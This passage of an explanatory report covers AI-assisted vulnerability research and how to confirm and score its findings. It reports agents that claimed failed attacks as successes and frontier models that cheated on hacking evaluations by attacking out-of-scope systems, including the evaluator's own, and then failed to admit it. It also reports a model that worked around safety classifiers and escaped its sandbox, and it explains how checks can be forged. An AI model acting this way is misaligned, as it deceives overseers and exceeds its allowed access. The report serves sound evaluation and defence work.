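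The new triggers went straight back into testing and led to only a few small findings. Kettle thinks the original 30,000 ideas had already covered most of the possibilities. He reviewed the model's ideas for other kinds of attack himself, because the testing program was built to find desyncs. He had added this output as an afterthought, but it led to what he considers the project's greatest discovery. Two of the ideas are leads with no proven harm so far. He named the third *Shared-Parser Confusion*.

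Some servers use the same code to read requests and replies. While analysing a desync in which a request carried the label meant for replies, the model suggested that this kind of shared code had led the server to apply a rule for replies to the request. In some runs, it also proposed that an attacker could use a request to exploit any feature meant for processing replies.

Kettle recognised that this could explain a lot, including why he had seen servers act on an instruction to set a cookie when it arrived in a request, although that instruction belongs in replies. When he searched for earlier work, the closest he found was an attack on the Apache web server by the researcher Orange Tsai, who had not generalised it to other servers. Kettle writes of himself and the system that "neither of us would have discovered it alone."

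The model produced the hypothesis. Kettle picked it out from the model's other output, judged that it was new, and saw how widely it might apply. He had no automated check for any of these steps. He expects the idea to lead to many more attacks in the coming years, but his paper does not report a systematic test of other reply features, so it is too early to say whether he is right.

### One expert, one subject and no control group

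Kettle's results are hard to generalise because his experience makes him a good judge of whether a desync attack is new. Someone who knew less might have accepted recycled ideas or believed the agents' mistaken reports. The subject also suited automation, because the specifications are public and a simple test can detect success. Kettle advises researchers who don't want to compete with AI to choose a topic where automated evaluation is extremely difficult.

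Kettle ran no control to measure what he could have found in the same time without AI, what a beginner could have found with the system, or what a program that altered requests at random could have found. The last comparison would be especially useful, since a garbled request started his first cascade. Older kinds of automation can also find new desync flaws. *The Silent Danger in HTTP* describes HDHunter, a tool that looks for differences in how servers handle the same input and that found 17 new desync vulnerabilities when tested on 19 web programs. A flaw in one program is a smaller discovery than a method that works on many, but this result suggests that Kettle might have found some of his 700 targets without a language model.

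Kettle also doesn't report how many hours he worked or how many false leads he examined by hand, so readers can't tell how much human time each discovery took.

PortSwigger has a commercial interest in the results. Risky Bulletin's *Sponsored* (2026), a podcast interview from May, discussed how the company would build the research into Burp Suite. *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* (Hughes, 2026), a post on PortSwigger's blog, describes the experiment and then the company's AI testing product, Burp AT. Kettle says the HTTP Terminator is unsuitable for a commercial product and is not part of Burp AT, although its lessons influenced Burp AT's design. A company that sells tools to professional testers benefits from the message that experts make AI much more powerful, so that conclusion deserves more caution than the vulnerabilities. Kettle has published the system's source code, so other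 researchers can try it.

Other sources offer some evidence that AI can invent attacks. Calif's *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* reports that OpenAI's Codex combined two techniques, both known for a decade, into an attack that can disable most major web servers. The author had helped review the part of HTTP/2 that the attack targets and had missed it. TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* argues that AI's main near-term advantage is making it easy to persist on attack paths people already understand. This describes much of Kettle's experiment fairly well, since the system tried thousands of variations on a known class of attack, but it doesn't describe Shared-Parser Confusion.

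Some press coverage stressed the limits of autonomy, as in the headline of WIRED's story, which also appears in WorldPing's *The Most Dangerous AI Hacking Techniques Still Have Humans in the Loop*. Kettle's answer to whether AI can do novel security research autonomously is "Absolutely", and he adds that an expert greatly amplifies what it can do. Risky Business' *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026) takes a similar view, but warns listeners not to expect such results from a single prompt.

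PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes putting the researcher back in "at exactly one point", the cascade, but this is true only of the system once it was running. Kettle also had to correct the agents' misunderstandings and fix the bug that hid some of their best ideas. He says the design of the testing program and the ability of the models both limit what autonomous cascades can achieve. He reports repeating only the rediscovery test with newer models, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would also make the larger connections he had to make himself.

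## Confirming that a finding is real

The HTTP Terminator's agents reported failed attacks as successes until Kettle moved the success check into code the agents couldn't change. Any auditor who searches with AI will face this problem, because a model can convincingly describe a flaw that doesn't exist. Each candidate finding therefore needs confirmation by a fixed rule, an AI judge or a person who reproduces the attack.

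### Rules, AI judges and people

A *fixed rule* is a condition that somebody writes in advance and a program checks, such as whether the server crashed or whether a private file appeared in a reply. Checking it takes little computing power and gives the same answer every time, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. A rule that searches for the word "password" will miss a leaked password that isn't labeled as one, and will flag a page that only explains how to change a password.

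An *AI judge* reads the evidence and decides whether it shows a real weakness, so it can handle cases that nobody planned for. In an audit procedure that the internet company Cloudflare wrote for its agents, some agents try to disprove each finding, and a fresh agent then checks any remaining findings against the source code.

Using a different judge is a better check than asking the same one again. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) showed seven small AI judges the same evidence ten times, and only 1.8% of the verdicts changed, so a judge that is wrong will usually stay wrong when asked again. Changing the models in a panel changed its verdict in 6 of 34 cases, which means the verdict depends partly on who chooses the models.

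A *person* who reproduces the attack can notice when the tool has misinterpreted a result. This is the slowest method, and the person may dismiss a real flaw. An attack may fail because the test machine has too little memory or the tester left out a step, even though the flaw is still there on the customer's machine.

Outsiders can learn little from a tool's confirmation of its own findings. Palo Alto Networks' NOVA reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in open-source projects after putting each one through its own validation process. According to Help Net Security, the company then compared the findings with public records and found 85 matches. Most of these became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them, which is good evidence that it can find real flaws before other people do. But the 85 matches make up only 0.6% of the total.

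### From 362 findings to 99

The security company Forescout has published an unusually full count of the findings that confirmation rules out. It tested ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices, including industrial and medical equipment, communicate over a network. Geller (2026) reported the results on 12 November in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*.

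Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes a process in which code scanners first flagged suspicious patterns, using 32 rules that the researchers had drawn from earlier investigations. Agents based on Claude models then checked whether an attacker could reach and exploit the suspect code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and produce a test that triggered the flaw, and researchers could step in to guide it.

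| Stage | Findings left |
|---|---|
| Automated analysis | 362 |
| After removing duplicates | 312 |
| After testing and review | 99 |

*Precision* is the share of candidates that turn out to be real. Here it was 99 out of 312, or about 32%. Some of the 213 candidates that failed may be real flaws that the team couldn't trigger, in which case the true precision is higher.

*Recall* is the share of existing flaws that a search finds. Nobody knows how many flaws the ten stacks contain, so Forescout used 82 known ones as a sample. The system found 33 of them, or about 40%. It did best on memory errors in code that handles network traffic and worse on mistakes in logic or design, such as "random" values that an attacker could predict. Its true recall may be lower than 40%, because some of the 32 rules could have come from flaws in the sample.

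The other 66 confirmed flaws were new. Forescout reported 54 of them to the software's developers, believing that they still affected the latest versions. Several projects have issued fixes, and Siemens has identified affected products. These responses are stronger confirmation than Forescout's own tests because they show that the people responsible for the code agreed.

The automated analysis took about 10 hours. Validation took about 80, or roughly 15 minutes for each of the 312 candidates and 48 minutes per confirmed flaw. These are averages, and a reviewer can probably dismiss some candidates at a glance and spend hours on others. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours* describes the 80 hours as manual work. If the software also ran tests during that time, people spent less than 15 minutes on each candidate on average.

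Confirmation also probably cost more than the models did. Forescout puts its total spending on models at $1,200 to $2,300, while 80 hours of an expert's time would cost $4,000 even at $50 an hour. Infosecurity Magazine gives Forescout's figure of $2.58 per finding, which is the $935 cost of the code analysis divided by all 362 initial findings, including duplicates and false ones. Dividing by the 99 real flaws gives about $9.40 per flaw.

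### The comparison with nine months of work

Forescout compares its 90 hours with about nine months of work without AI. The nine months cover only the manual code analysis in Project Memoria, the company's earlier study of the same kind of software. The whole project ran for 18 months and found 97 vulnerabilities in 14 stacks, according to Forescout's *Project Memoria*. Dos Santos (2023) listed fuzzing among the project's methods in a presentation, so the work wasn't purely manual.

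The 90 hours exclude the time it took to build the system. Researchers had to write and refine the scanning rules, prepare environments to run the software, and improve the agents' instructions. They also knew much of the software already, because seven of the ten stacks had featured in earlier research. A team without this experience would need longer, though it could reuse the system on later targets with little extra work.

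The two figures may also use different units. One person working full-time for nine months would work about 1,500 hours, or about 17 times as long as the AI-assisted search. If nine months and 90 hours are both calendar time, the ratio is about 70. The labour saved depends on how many people worked on each study.

The new system found 66 flaws that nobody had reported but missed 49 of the 82 known ones, so a company that replaced its older methods with this system would have gained many findings and lost others. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of research, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI had greatly compressed the work but had not removed the need for expert researchers.

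### Other searches with many false leads

Finite State, a product security company, used AI to examine the built-in software of routers, car parts and industrial controllers, and had a lower confirmation rate. Initial triage left 802 candidate flaws that might let an attacker run commands on a device. The researchers demonstrated 68 of them, or 8.5%, with a repeatable attack.

Finite State's results aren't directly comparable with Forescout's, so they don't show that its system was four times less accurate. Its researchers looked for a different kind of flaw and counted only those they could exploit in the software as shipped. They often had to run that software on an imitation of the device, which the company lists among the obstacles to proving a flaw. Some of the other 734 candidates may therefore be real. Finite State's figures come from a press release for a conference talk, so they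 are less detailed than Forescout's.

Contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking competition in May 2026, also had to discard many AI findings. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) was written by a researcher who helped question the contestants about some of the AI products they had attacked. All of these teams had used a language model, if only to write the required paper. Many had used a coding agent to look for bugs, and everyone reported a high false positive rate at that stage.

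The Trend Micro researcher was not surprised, because ordinary bug hunting also leads to many dead ends, and thinks the main advantage of AI is speed. This makes sense for a contest, where a team needs only one working exploit and can discard the other findings. A company that asks for an audit receives every finding in the report, so it has to spend time on each false one. The teams gave no figures, and their tools dated from May, so their experience can't show whether newer models are more accurate.

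### Checks that an attacker can fake

In all these cases, the tests could go wrong by accident. Fujiyama and Shamim asked in September 2026 whether somebody could deliberately make a tool confirm a flaw that doesn't exist. They studied a system that tests web services by generating attacks, having AI models judge the results, and applying fixed rules to confirm findings. The system labels a finding that satisfies a rule "confirmed by observation", which makes it sound like an established fact.

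The attacker in this study can write part of the tested service's responses. A customer of a service that many companies share might be able to do this, and so might someone who has broken into one of the service's suppliers. If a security team deals with confirmed findings first, the attacker could use false ones to delay work on the real ones.

Fujiyama and Shamim propose that an attacker can forge a check when data the attacker controls reaches the decision and the attacker can also know the value that decides the result.

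One of the system's checks requests a page without logging in and looks for words that suggest private data. The attacker can write on the page and can guess the words, so both conditions hold. Even a sentence assuring people that no password is returned would trigger the check. These designs are safe from such an attacker:

- *A secret value*. The tester invents a random value for each test and looks for it in a place it would reach only if the attack had worked. The attacker can write there but doesn't know the value.
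- *A callback*. The test tries to make the service contact a computer that belongs to the tester. The contact itself is the evidence, and nothing in the service's reply affects the decision.
- *A read-back*. The tester tries to change another user's record, then logs in separately to see whether the record has changed.

Nine of the system's 15 checks could be forged. A check's complexity made no difference. One that used only a single time limit could be forged, while one that used 14 words or values was safe.

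The researchers had developed their two conditions on these 15 checks, so they tested the conditions on 16 others, recording a prediction for each check before writing any attacks. They forged all 12 checks they had predicted they could, and their attacks on the other four failed. The chance of picking those four at random is 1 in 1,820. But after one wrong prediction, the researchers changed the rules to let the attacker insert a line break. Under the original rules, 13 of the 16 predictions were right.

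They then tested the public templates for a scanner called Nuclei, which contain 12,203 checks by 1,611 contributors. They could score 10,925 of these from the written specifications and forged 10,325, or 94.5%. The two conditions correctly predicted whether a check could be forged 99.9% of the time, but calling every check forgeable would have been right 94.5% of the time, and they counted the 585 checks beyond the attacker's reach as safe by definition. The more useful result is that nearly 96% of the 12,203 checks relied only on what the scanned computer had sent, so forgeable checks are common.

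A forgeable check can still work well when nobody is trying to fool it. But when the researchers set up their own server to return five fabricated replies containing no private data, their system confirmed three as vulnerabilities. They did not run the templates against real websites, and they don't know how often attackers can write the replies.

### Fooling a rule and fooling a judge

Fujiyama and Shamim found that a fixed rule for confirming findings was easier to fool than AI judges. They gradually increased the share of a reply that the attacker controlled and recorded how often each method confirmed a false finding. They defined the breaking point as the share at which this rate had risen halfway to its maximum. The rule's breaking point was 2% of the reply, or about six characters. The median for the AI judges was 50%, or about 157 characters.

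That median covers only five of the eight judges, because the attacker hardly ever fooled the other three. With enough control, the attacker got past the rule every time and fooled the five judges in 22% to 84% of cases.

In this test, however, the attacks came from a fixed list. When the researchers searched for the shortest working attack in each case, they fooled four judges in eight or nine of 12 cases, using a median of 20 to 79 characters. One of the four was a DeepSeek model that had never been fooled in the first test. Nasr and colleagues similarly found that adaptive attacks defeated defences that had resisted fixed ones. The judges were small models that can run on a single graphics card, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models that companies now use.

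The methods that were hard to fool also confirmed fewer findings. The last column shows averages over all the levels of control the attacker had.

| Method | Findings confirmed without an attack | False findings confirmed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 100% | 97% |
| Most easily fooled judge | 97% | 29% |
| Judge hardest to fool | 61% | 0% |
| Majority of six judges | 55% | 6% |
| Rule first, then the six judges | 100% | 99% |

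The system's own rules determined which findings counted as real, so the rule's 100% is not evidence of accuracy. For the same reason, some findings that the judges rejected may have been false. Two human experts were supposed to label a sample independently, but they had not done so when the paper appeared.

Using the rule first and the judges second was the worst choice under attack, because the attacker had to fool only the rule or the judges, not both. Requiring both to agree would have fixed this, but it would also have confirmed none of the findings.

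Better programming didn't solve the problem either. The researchers wrote six versions of the check for private data. In 88% of cases, one sentence fooled the two that searched for words. Two others looked for values that resembled a password or key, so ordinary sentences didn't fool them, but they raised false alarms on 79% and 66% of untampered replies. Some version of this trade-off will probably remain as long as a check has to rely on text that the attacker wrote.

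### Evidence from somewhere else

The researchers recommend moving the deciding evidence to a place the attacker can't write to. They tested a policy that confirms a finding if at least one unforgeable check or at least two forgeable checks support it. Over 1,932 attacks, the share of false findings that the system confirmed fell from 97% to 0%.

The policy also confirmed only about seven (18%) of the 39 findings that the original rules had accepted. Most of the others were supported by just one forgeable check. To avoid losing them, Fujiyama and Shamim added a third verdict, "escalate", which sends a finding to a person when there is some evidence for it but not enough to confirm it. With this option, the system either confirmed or escalated all 39.

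The paper argues that escalation takes analysts' time only during an attack, because the system never escalated a harmless reply that nobody had tampered with. But with no attack under way, it did escalate about 32 of the 39 findings that the researchers treat as real. The policy prevents a false finding from passing as fact, but an attacker can still waste people's time, since 97% of the attacked findings went to a person.

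These protections fail if the scanned computer is hostile. To test for a callback, the scanner has to send the computer an address to contact, and a hostile computer can contact that address even if it doesn't have the flaw. It also receives the secret values, so it can repeat them. A hostile computer could fake a positive result on every scanner check. Fujiyama and Shamim point out that automated tools for sorting bug bounty reports work under these conditions.

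Some flaws are easier to confirm safely than others. Many of Forescout's findings were memory errors. When a memory error crashes a program, the operating system detects the crash, so the evidence doesn't depend on the program's own reply. A missing permission check may leave no evidence except a reply containing somebody else's data. For these flaws, the tester has to prepare a test in advance, for example by setting up two test accounts and putting a secret value in one of them.

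About 84% of the study's evidence came from a single application, although the Nuclei templates suggest that the problem is widespread. One of the two authors works for OmiCore, which develops the system they tested, but they report the system's defects openly. The study measured only false confirmations, so it doesn't show how easily an attacker could hide a real flaw.

### A better check for the invoice assistant

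The scanner in the invoice example might count an attack as a success if the word "sent" appears in the assistant's reply. Whoever writes the invoice can influence that reply and easily guess the word, so they can forge a success. The check could also report a false success without any attacker, for instance if the assistant quotes a supplier who wrote that the goods were sent on Tuesday.

An auditor could instead add a fictional supplier to a test copy of the supplier list, with a new account number for each test. The test invoice would tell the assistant to send the list to a mailbox the auditor controls. Under the rule, the weakness would count as confirmed only if that test's account number arrived in the mailbox. An outsider who writes invoices wouldn't know the number, and the assistant couldn't pass the test just by claiming to have sent an email.

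The number must appear only in the supplier list. If the auditor also put it in the invoice, the assistant could repeat it without opening the list, and the test would no longer be evidence of a leak.

The third verdict helps catch some real failures that this rule would otherwise miss. For example, the mail log might show that the assistant tried to send the list but the mail server blocked the message, or the message might arrive with the suppliers' names but no account numbers. The rule should pass both cases to a person, because the assistant followed the attacker's instruction even though the number never arrived.

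### Agents that take shortcuts

An agent running a security test can do much of what a hostile computer can do. It often knows the secret values and can write to the places that a check reads for evidence. It may also have been told to keep going until it succeeds.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to attack a simulated system within set rules to find a hidden piece of text, or flag. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by breaking the rules or going outside the task's scope. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

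Some models searched the internet for solutions or probed the test software for the answer. Others attacked computers that weren't part of the task, including the one they were running on. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible, and a model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

A flag shows that the agent has the text, but not how the agent got it. In a test of ability, a shortcut makes the model look more capable than it is, and in an audit it could lead to a report of a weakness that no real attacker could use.

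Asking the agent whether it cheated is an unreliable check. The models often failed to admit cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut either. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

AISI used another AI model to search the records of each run for cheating, and tested this monitor against examples people had identified by hand. The monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. People at AISI also read the records before the institute publishes any results on a model's abilities. AISI believes no undetected cheating has affected its published results, but it can't be certain, and it expects cheating to become harder to detect as models improve.

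Cheating sometimes succeeds. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests and found models that had looked up published solutions to hacking challenges.

Security testers report similar behaviour. PentesterLab's *Reward hacking, shrinking harnesses, LLM-first SAST and agents that cheat* (2026) warns that an agent asked to prove a weakness may quietly change the target's settings or use information that a real attacker wouldn't have. With the invoice assistant, an agent with an administrator's account could turn off the filter on outgoing mail and then show that the supplier list leaks. The auditor would receive a genuine message, and even the check with the secret account number would confirm the finding.

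PentesterLab, which trains people in security testing, recommends enforcing the attacker's starting position instead of only describing it in the prompt, and repeating every successful attack from that position. To repeat the attack on the invoice assistant, the auditor would restore a clean copy of the system and send the saved invoice from an outside address, without using the agent.

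## Judging exploitability and impact

Suppose the auditor of the invoice assistant has replayed the attack from an outside address on a clean copy of the system, and the test account number has arrived in the mailbox. The weakness is real, but the auditor still can't say how serious it is. That depends on whether an attacker could reach it in the company's live system, what conditions the attack requires, whether another weakness makes it worse, and what the company would lose.

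### What a CVSS score covers

Auditors often express severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a set of multiple-choice answers into a number from 0 to 10. A US non-profit that supports security incident teams maintains it. In the current version, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the *Base metrics* describe the flaw itself:

- *Attack vector*: whether the attacker can strike over a network or has to be nearby, use the machine itself or physically touch it.
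- *Attack complexity*: whether the attacker has to get around protections built into the system.
- *Attack requirements*: whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's full control, such as two events happening in the right order.
- *Privileges required*: whether the attacker needs no account, an ordinary one or an administrator's.
- *User interaction*: whether somebody else has to do something, and whether they do it knowingly.
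- *Impact*: how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the attack destroys, both in the vulnerable system and in others that depend on it.

A score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, and anything lower is low.

The Base score is deliberately pessimistic. The scorer assumes that the attacker knows everything about the flaw, that the system has whatever settings the attack needs, and that the impact is the reasonable worst case across different deployments. Two other groups of metrics can correct for this. *Threat metrics* lower the score if, for instance, nobody has published a way to exploit the flaw. *Environmental metrics* adjust it for one organisation's defences and for how much the system matters there. Only the organisation that runs the software can supply the environmental values, and any it leaves blank count as the worst case.

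Most published CVSS scores leave the Threat and Environmental metrics blank. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) provides only Base metrics, and gives a flaw the maximum score of 10.0 if the vendor publishes no details. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, which describes this practice, also states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". FIRST excludes the number of customers affected, the money lost and legal duties from the score, and expects companies to weigh these separately.

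An AI tool that has only the source code can therefore answer many of the Base questions but hardly any of the environmental ones.

### One flaw at two companies

Suppose a company's invoice assistant opens every attachment that arrives, can read ten years of correspondence, and sends messages without approval. Anyone on the internet can exploit a flaw in it to get a large amount of confidential data, without an account or help from a user. If the attack does no damage to integrity or availability, the flaw scores 8.7.

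The vendor would probably publish that figure. The second company has set up the assistant more cautiously, so it can replace some of the vendor's answers with its own. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Difference at the second company | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | High |
| The assistant can read only this month's invoices | 6.9 | Medium |
| It accepts invoices only from suppliers with an account | 5.3 | Medium |
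| A clerk has to approve each outgoing message | 4.8 | Medium |

The code and the planted instruction are the same at both companies, but one company should treat the flaw as urgent, while the other can probably wait for the vendor's next update.

The last row also shows how crude the scheme is. Approval takes half a point off the score whether the clerk reads every message and might stop every leak, or approves them all without looking and stops none. The auditor would have to watch the clerk at work to find out how much approval should lower the score.

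### A crash that the model set aside

In June 2026, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits began a project to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that its engineers, working with models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, filed 51 issues and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects in the first week. By November, the project had reported 2,055 issues and maintainers had accepted 472 fixes, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*.

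One target was zlib, a compression library that many other programs use. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes asking the model to find a specific class of dangerous bug without telling it how to search. The model concluded that rereading such heavily reviewed code would be a poor use of effort, so it built a set of fuzzers instead. Trail of Bits estimates that an expert would have needed two to three weeks to build them.

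Early on, a fuzzer caused a real crash. An attacker could trigger it only if the program using zlib had first put the library into a state that was extraordinarily unlikely in practice. The model recorded the crash as unreachable, carried on without human help, and later found several flaws with more impact. Trail of Bits thinks weaker models would tend to report a crash like this.

The model made this sensible judgment about exploitability on its own. But Trail of Bits credits the result partly to a strict definition of a reportable finding that people had written into the goal. Without such rules, Trail of Bits expects a model to report many harmless errors with great confidence.

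It is also hard to prove that a flaw in a library is unreachable, because that depends on every program that uses the library, and some obscure program might create the unlikely state. The report describes one crash that the model was apparently right to set aside, but it doesn't give the total number set aside or how many of those were serious, and nobody normally goes back to check them.

### A crash that led to stolen logins

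A flaw in Vinyl Cache shows what can go wrong when a model dismisses a crash. Vinyl Cache, formerly Varnish Cache, is a server program that stands in front of a website and answers repeat requests from memory. The security company Calif gives its own account of the discovery in *MAD Bugs*.

Calif first asked Claude Opus 4.7 to find what an attacker without an account could reach. Claude divided the work among several subagents. One examined the faulty function but missed the flaw because it assumed that a comparison inside the function worked as its name suggested. A second subagent checked the comparison and found that it could accept a shortened name as a match. The subagent concluded that an attacker could crash part of the program, which would then restart by itself. Calif agreed that this would have little impact in practice.

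The researchers then gave the earlier work to Claude Mythos Preview and asked it to find a flaw that somebody without an account could use to corrupt memory or expose customers' data. Mythos found a slightly different input that avoided the crash and caused a desync between Vinyl Cache and the server behind it. Kettle studied this kind of flaw. In Calif's demonstration shop, the attack captured a customer's login within seconds of the customer's visit.

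Calif changed the model, the instructions and the starting material at once, so the case doesn't show which of them mattered. Mythos may be better at this work. But the new instructions also specified the harm to look for, so a crash that repaired itself could no longer count as an answer.

People had made the same mistake as the second subagent. One of Vinyl Cache's core maintainers had written a fix by September 2025, seven months before Calif's report, and it had gone into a related internal project. Nobody there realised that the bug affected security, so nobody checked whether Vinyl Cache needed the fix too. Fixed versions of Vinyl Cache came out in May 2026.

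Even after everyone understood the attack, its severity remained unsettled. Tenable's *CVE-2026-50052* (2026) lists a critical score of 9.1 under CVSS version 3 and a low score of 2.3 under version 4. The change of version explains very little of the difference, because carrying the version 3 answers over to version 4, with no special attack requirements, would have given a score of 9.3.

The difference comes from the answers. The version 3 answers describe an easy attack that exposes and alters a great deal of data, while the version 4 answers describe a difficult attack that exposes a little data and alters nothing. The project's own advisory, which Coopersmith (2026), in *Vinyl Cache / Varnish Cache HTTP/2 parsing deficiency [CVE-2026-50052]*, forwarded to a security mailing list, includes cache poisoning among the possible results. Cache poisoning changes what other visitors receive,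 so "alters nothing" is hard to defend. The version 3 answers are arguably too severe, since an attacker also needs another visitor to send a request at the right time.

The attack works only if a site has turned on support for HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's protocol. Vinyl Cache leaves this support off by default, so neither score matters much for many sites. FIRST's rules require scorers to assume it is on. An administrator can check the setting in a minute, and the result is more informative than either score.

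### Combining minor flaws

Models may be better than scanners at spotting minor flaws that are serious when combined, such as the invoice assistant's injection weakness and the mail filter that ignores its messages. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, Palo Alto Networks says it found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with the five to ten it usually finds in a month. Its researchers also saw the models get better at linking seemingly minor flaws into working attacks. Axios gives no example, so it isn't clear how much of the linking the researchers did.

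PentesterLab (2026) discusses wp2shell, a published exploit chain in the website software WordPress. One flaw sent requests to the wrong part of the program. A researcher could reasonably have reported it as a way around a permission check and stopped there. Combined with a second flaw and several ordinary WordPress features, it let an attacker without an account run code on the server. PentesterLab doubts that one person would have built the whole chain alone, and argues that agents make it easy to keep investigating after a human researcher would have stopped.

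In Bishop Fox's *AI Finds Vulnerabilities. Security Experts Find Impact*, a consultant describes having the opposite experience during a web application audit. The consultant used AI, mainly Claude, to read about 30 code repositories. It quickly found that new users could skip phone number verification, but rated the impact as limited because they still needed an invitation code. After several hours of watching the live application's traffic, the consultant found that any activated account could retrieve an invitation code with practically unlimited uses. Someone with one genuine account could therefore create any number of others. The AI had already encountered the invitation mechanism but ruled it out as a problem.

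In the same audit, the model identified two places where an outsider could make the application fetch a web address of the outsider's choice, and treated them as similar. The consultant found that the first fetch ran on Google's servers, which could not reach the customer's internal network, so that finding was harmless. The second ran inside the customer's network. The model's assessment was that an attacker could not see what the application fetched there, but when the consultant changed one field in the request, the reply appeared in a picture.

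Bishop Fox sells the work of human testers, and its estimate that AI did 80% of the audit and people did the important 20% is only an impression. The comparison was also unequal, because the consultant experimented on the running application while the model mostly had the source code. Calif's model found the greater impact after someone told it to keep looking. The same instruction, together with access to the running application, might have helped the model in Bishop Fox's audit.

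### How often experts agree with a model's ratings

Anthropic has published the largest comparison of severity ratings by a model and by people. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202:

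| Reviewers' conclusion | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

Mythos was therefore much better at recognising real flaws than at judging how much they mattered. It overrated the importance of about 31% of the real flaws. The security company XBOW similarly reported, in a blog post that Axios covered, that Mythos sometimes overstated the practical significance of its findings.

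Agreement was much higher in an earlier sample. According to WaveSpeedAI, expert contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%. In the later set, exact agreement on the real findings was at most 69%. The earlier reports may have been a different mix. If most of them had the same severity, for example, a model could have scored well by always giving that rating. Agreement would also be higher if the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own. The later sample deserves more weight because it is almost nine times larger.

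Neither sample shows how often Mythos underrates a flaw. The May figures cover only findings that it had rated high or critical. A mistake like the one with Vinyl Cache would be among the other 16,817 findings, which the reviewers had less reason to open because Anthropic gives priority to severe ones. In a fair test, experts would rate a random selection of findings from every severity level without seeing the model's ratings.

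The reviewers' ratings are an imperfect standard, since experts disagree too. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for IBM Corporation* (2026) records that IBM and NIST disagreed about whether an attacker needed an account to exploit the same flaw.

A finding can also be valid without being exploitable. Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and confirmed 94.2% as real. That figure includes flaws in code that an attacker can't normally reach and flaws that a project considers outside its threat model. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact, though a slow one. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported. The dashboard shows separate ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer, so readers should eventually be able to compare Claude's judgment with that of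 the maintainers, who know each program best.

### Rating what a model does

CVSS suits a flaw like the one in Vinyl Cache, where the same input always has the same effect and correcting a line of code removes the flaw. A model's behaviour varies between runs, but FIRST states that attack complexity does not depend on how many attempts an attacker needs. An injection that works 30% of the time could therefore get the same score as one that works once in 1,000 attempts. A scorer could treat the uncertainty as an attack requirement, as FIRST does when an attacker has to win a race between two events, but that rating would also be the same however rarely the attack succeeds.

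With misuse, it may not even be clear whether anything went wrong. If a model writes a program that searches a network for open doors, it may be helping a security team or a burglar. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe how the company Scale AI deals with this by scoring each conversation twice:

- *Request posture* is how harmful the user's request was. Graders decide this from the prompt alone, because a harmless answer makes a prompt look innocent and a dangerous answer makes the same prompt look malicious.
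- *Capability uplift* is how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. Graders consider what the user would still have to supply. Someone who receives an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code only has to aim it.

Together, the scores place a finding at one of three levels, from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium). The more harmful the request, the less help the model has to give to fail. Giving the user a working scanner is a medium finding if they wanted to check their own code and a critical one if they named a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, because an attacker may ask for a tool in several harmless-looking pieces. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, which CVSS has no way to record.

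This method makes the graders' reasoning much easier to check than a single rating would. However, the two users in the scanner example get the same program. Graders rate the model's answer as less severe when an attacker doesn't mention a target, even though the attacker can add one later. The rating depends partly on how much warning the model had, which is reasonable for judging the model but less so for estimating the damage.

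The scores also don't account for what an attacker could get elsewhere. An answer that brings a user much closer to an attack may add little if a free model gives the same answer. Scale AI sent 1,849 misuse prompts to six models. An AI judge found that the most permissive model, whose weights anyone can download, gave usable offensive help on 44% of the prompts, while every closed frontier model did so on less than 16%.

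Developers face a related problem when they rate what their own agents do. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. It says this happened in under 0.01% of monitored outputs, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task. But a rate of 0.01% would still mean 100 cases in a million outputs, and deleting a file does the same damage even if the agent meant to help. An outside partner also saw the model use a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment it was supposed to stay in, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity. An auditor of the sandbox might well rate the same flaw higher, because the next agent to use it could be following an attacker's instructions.

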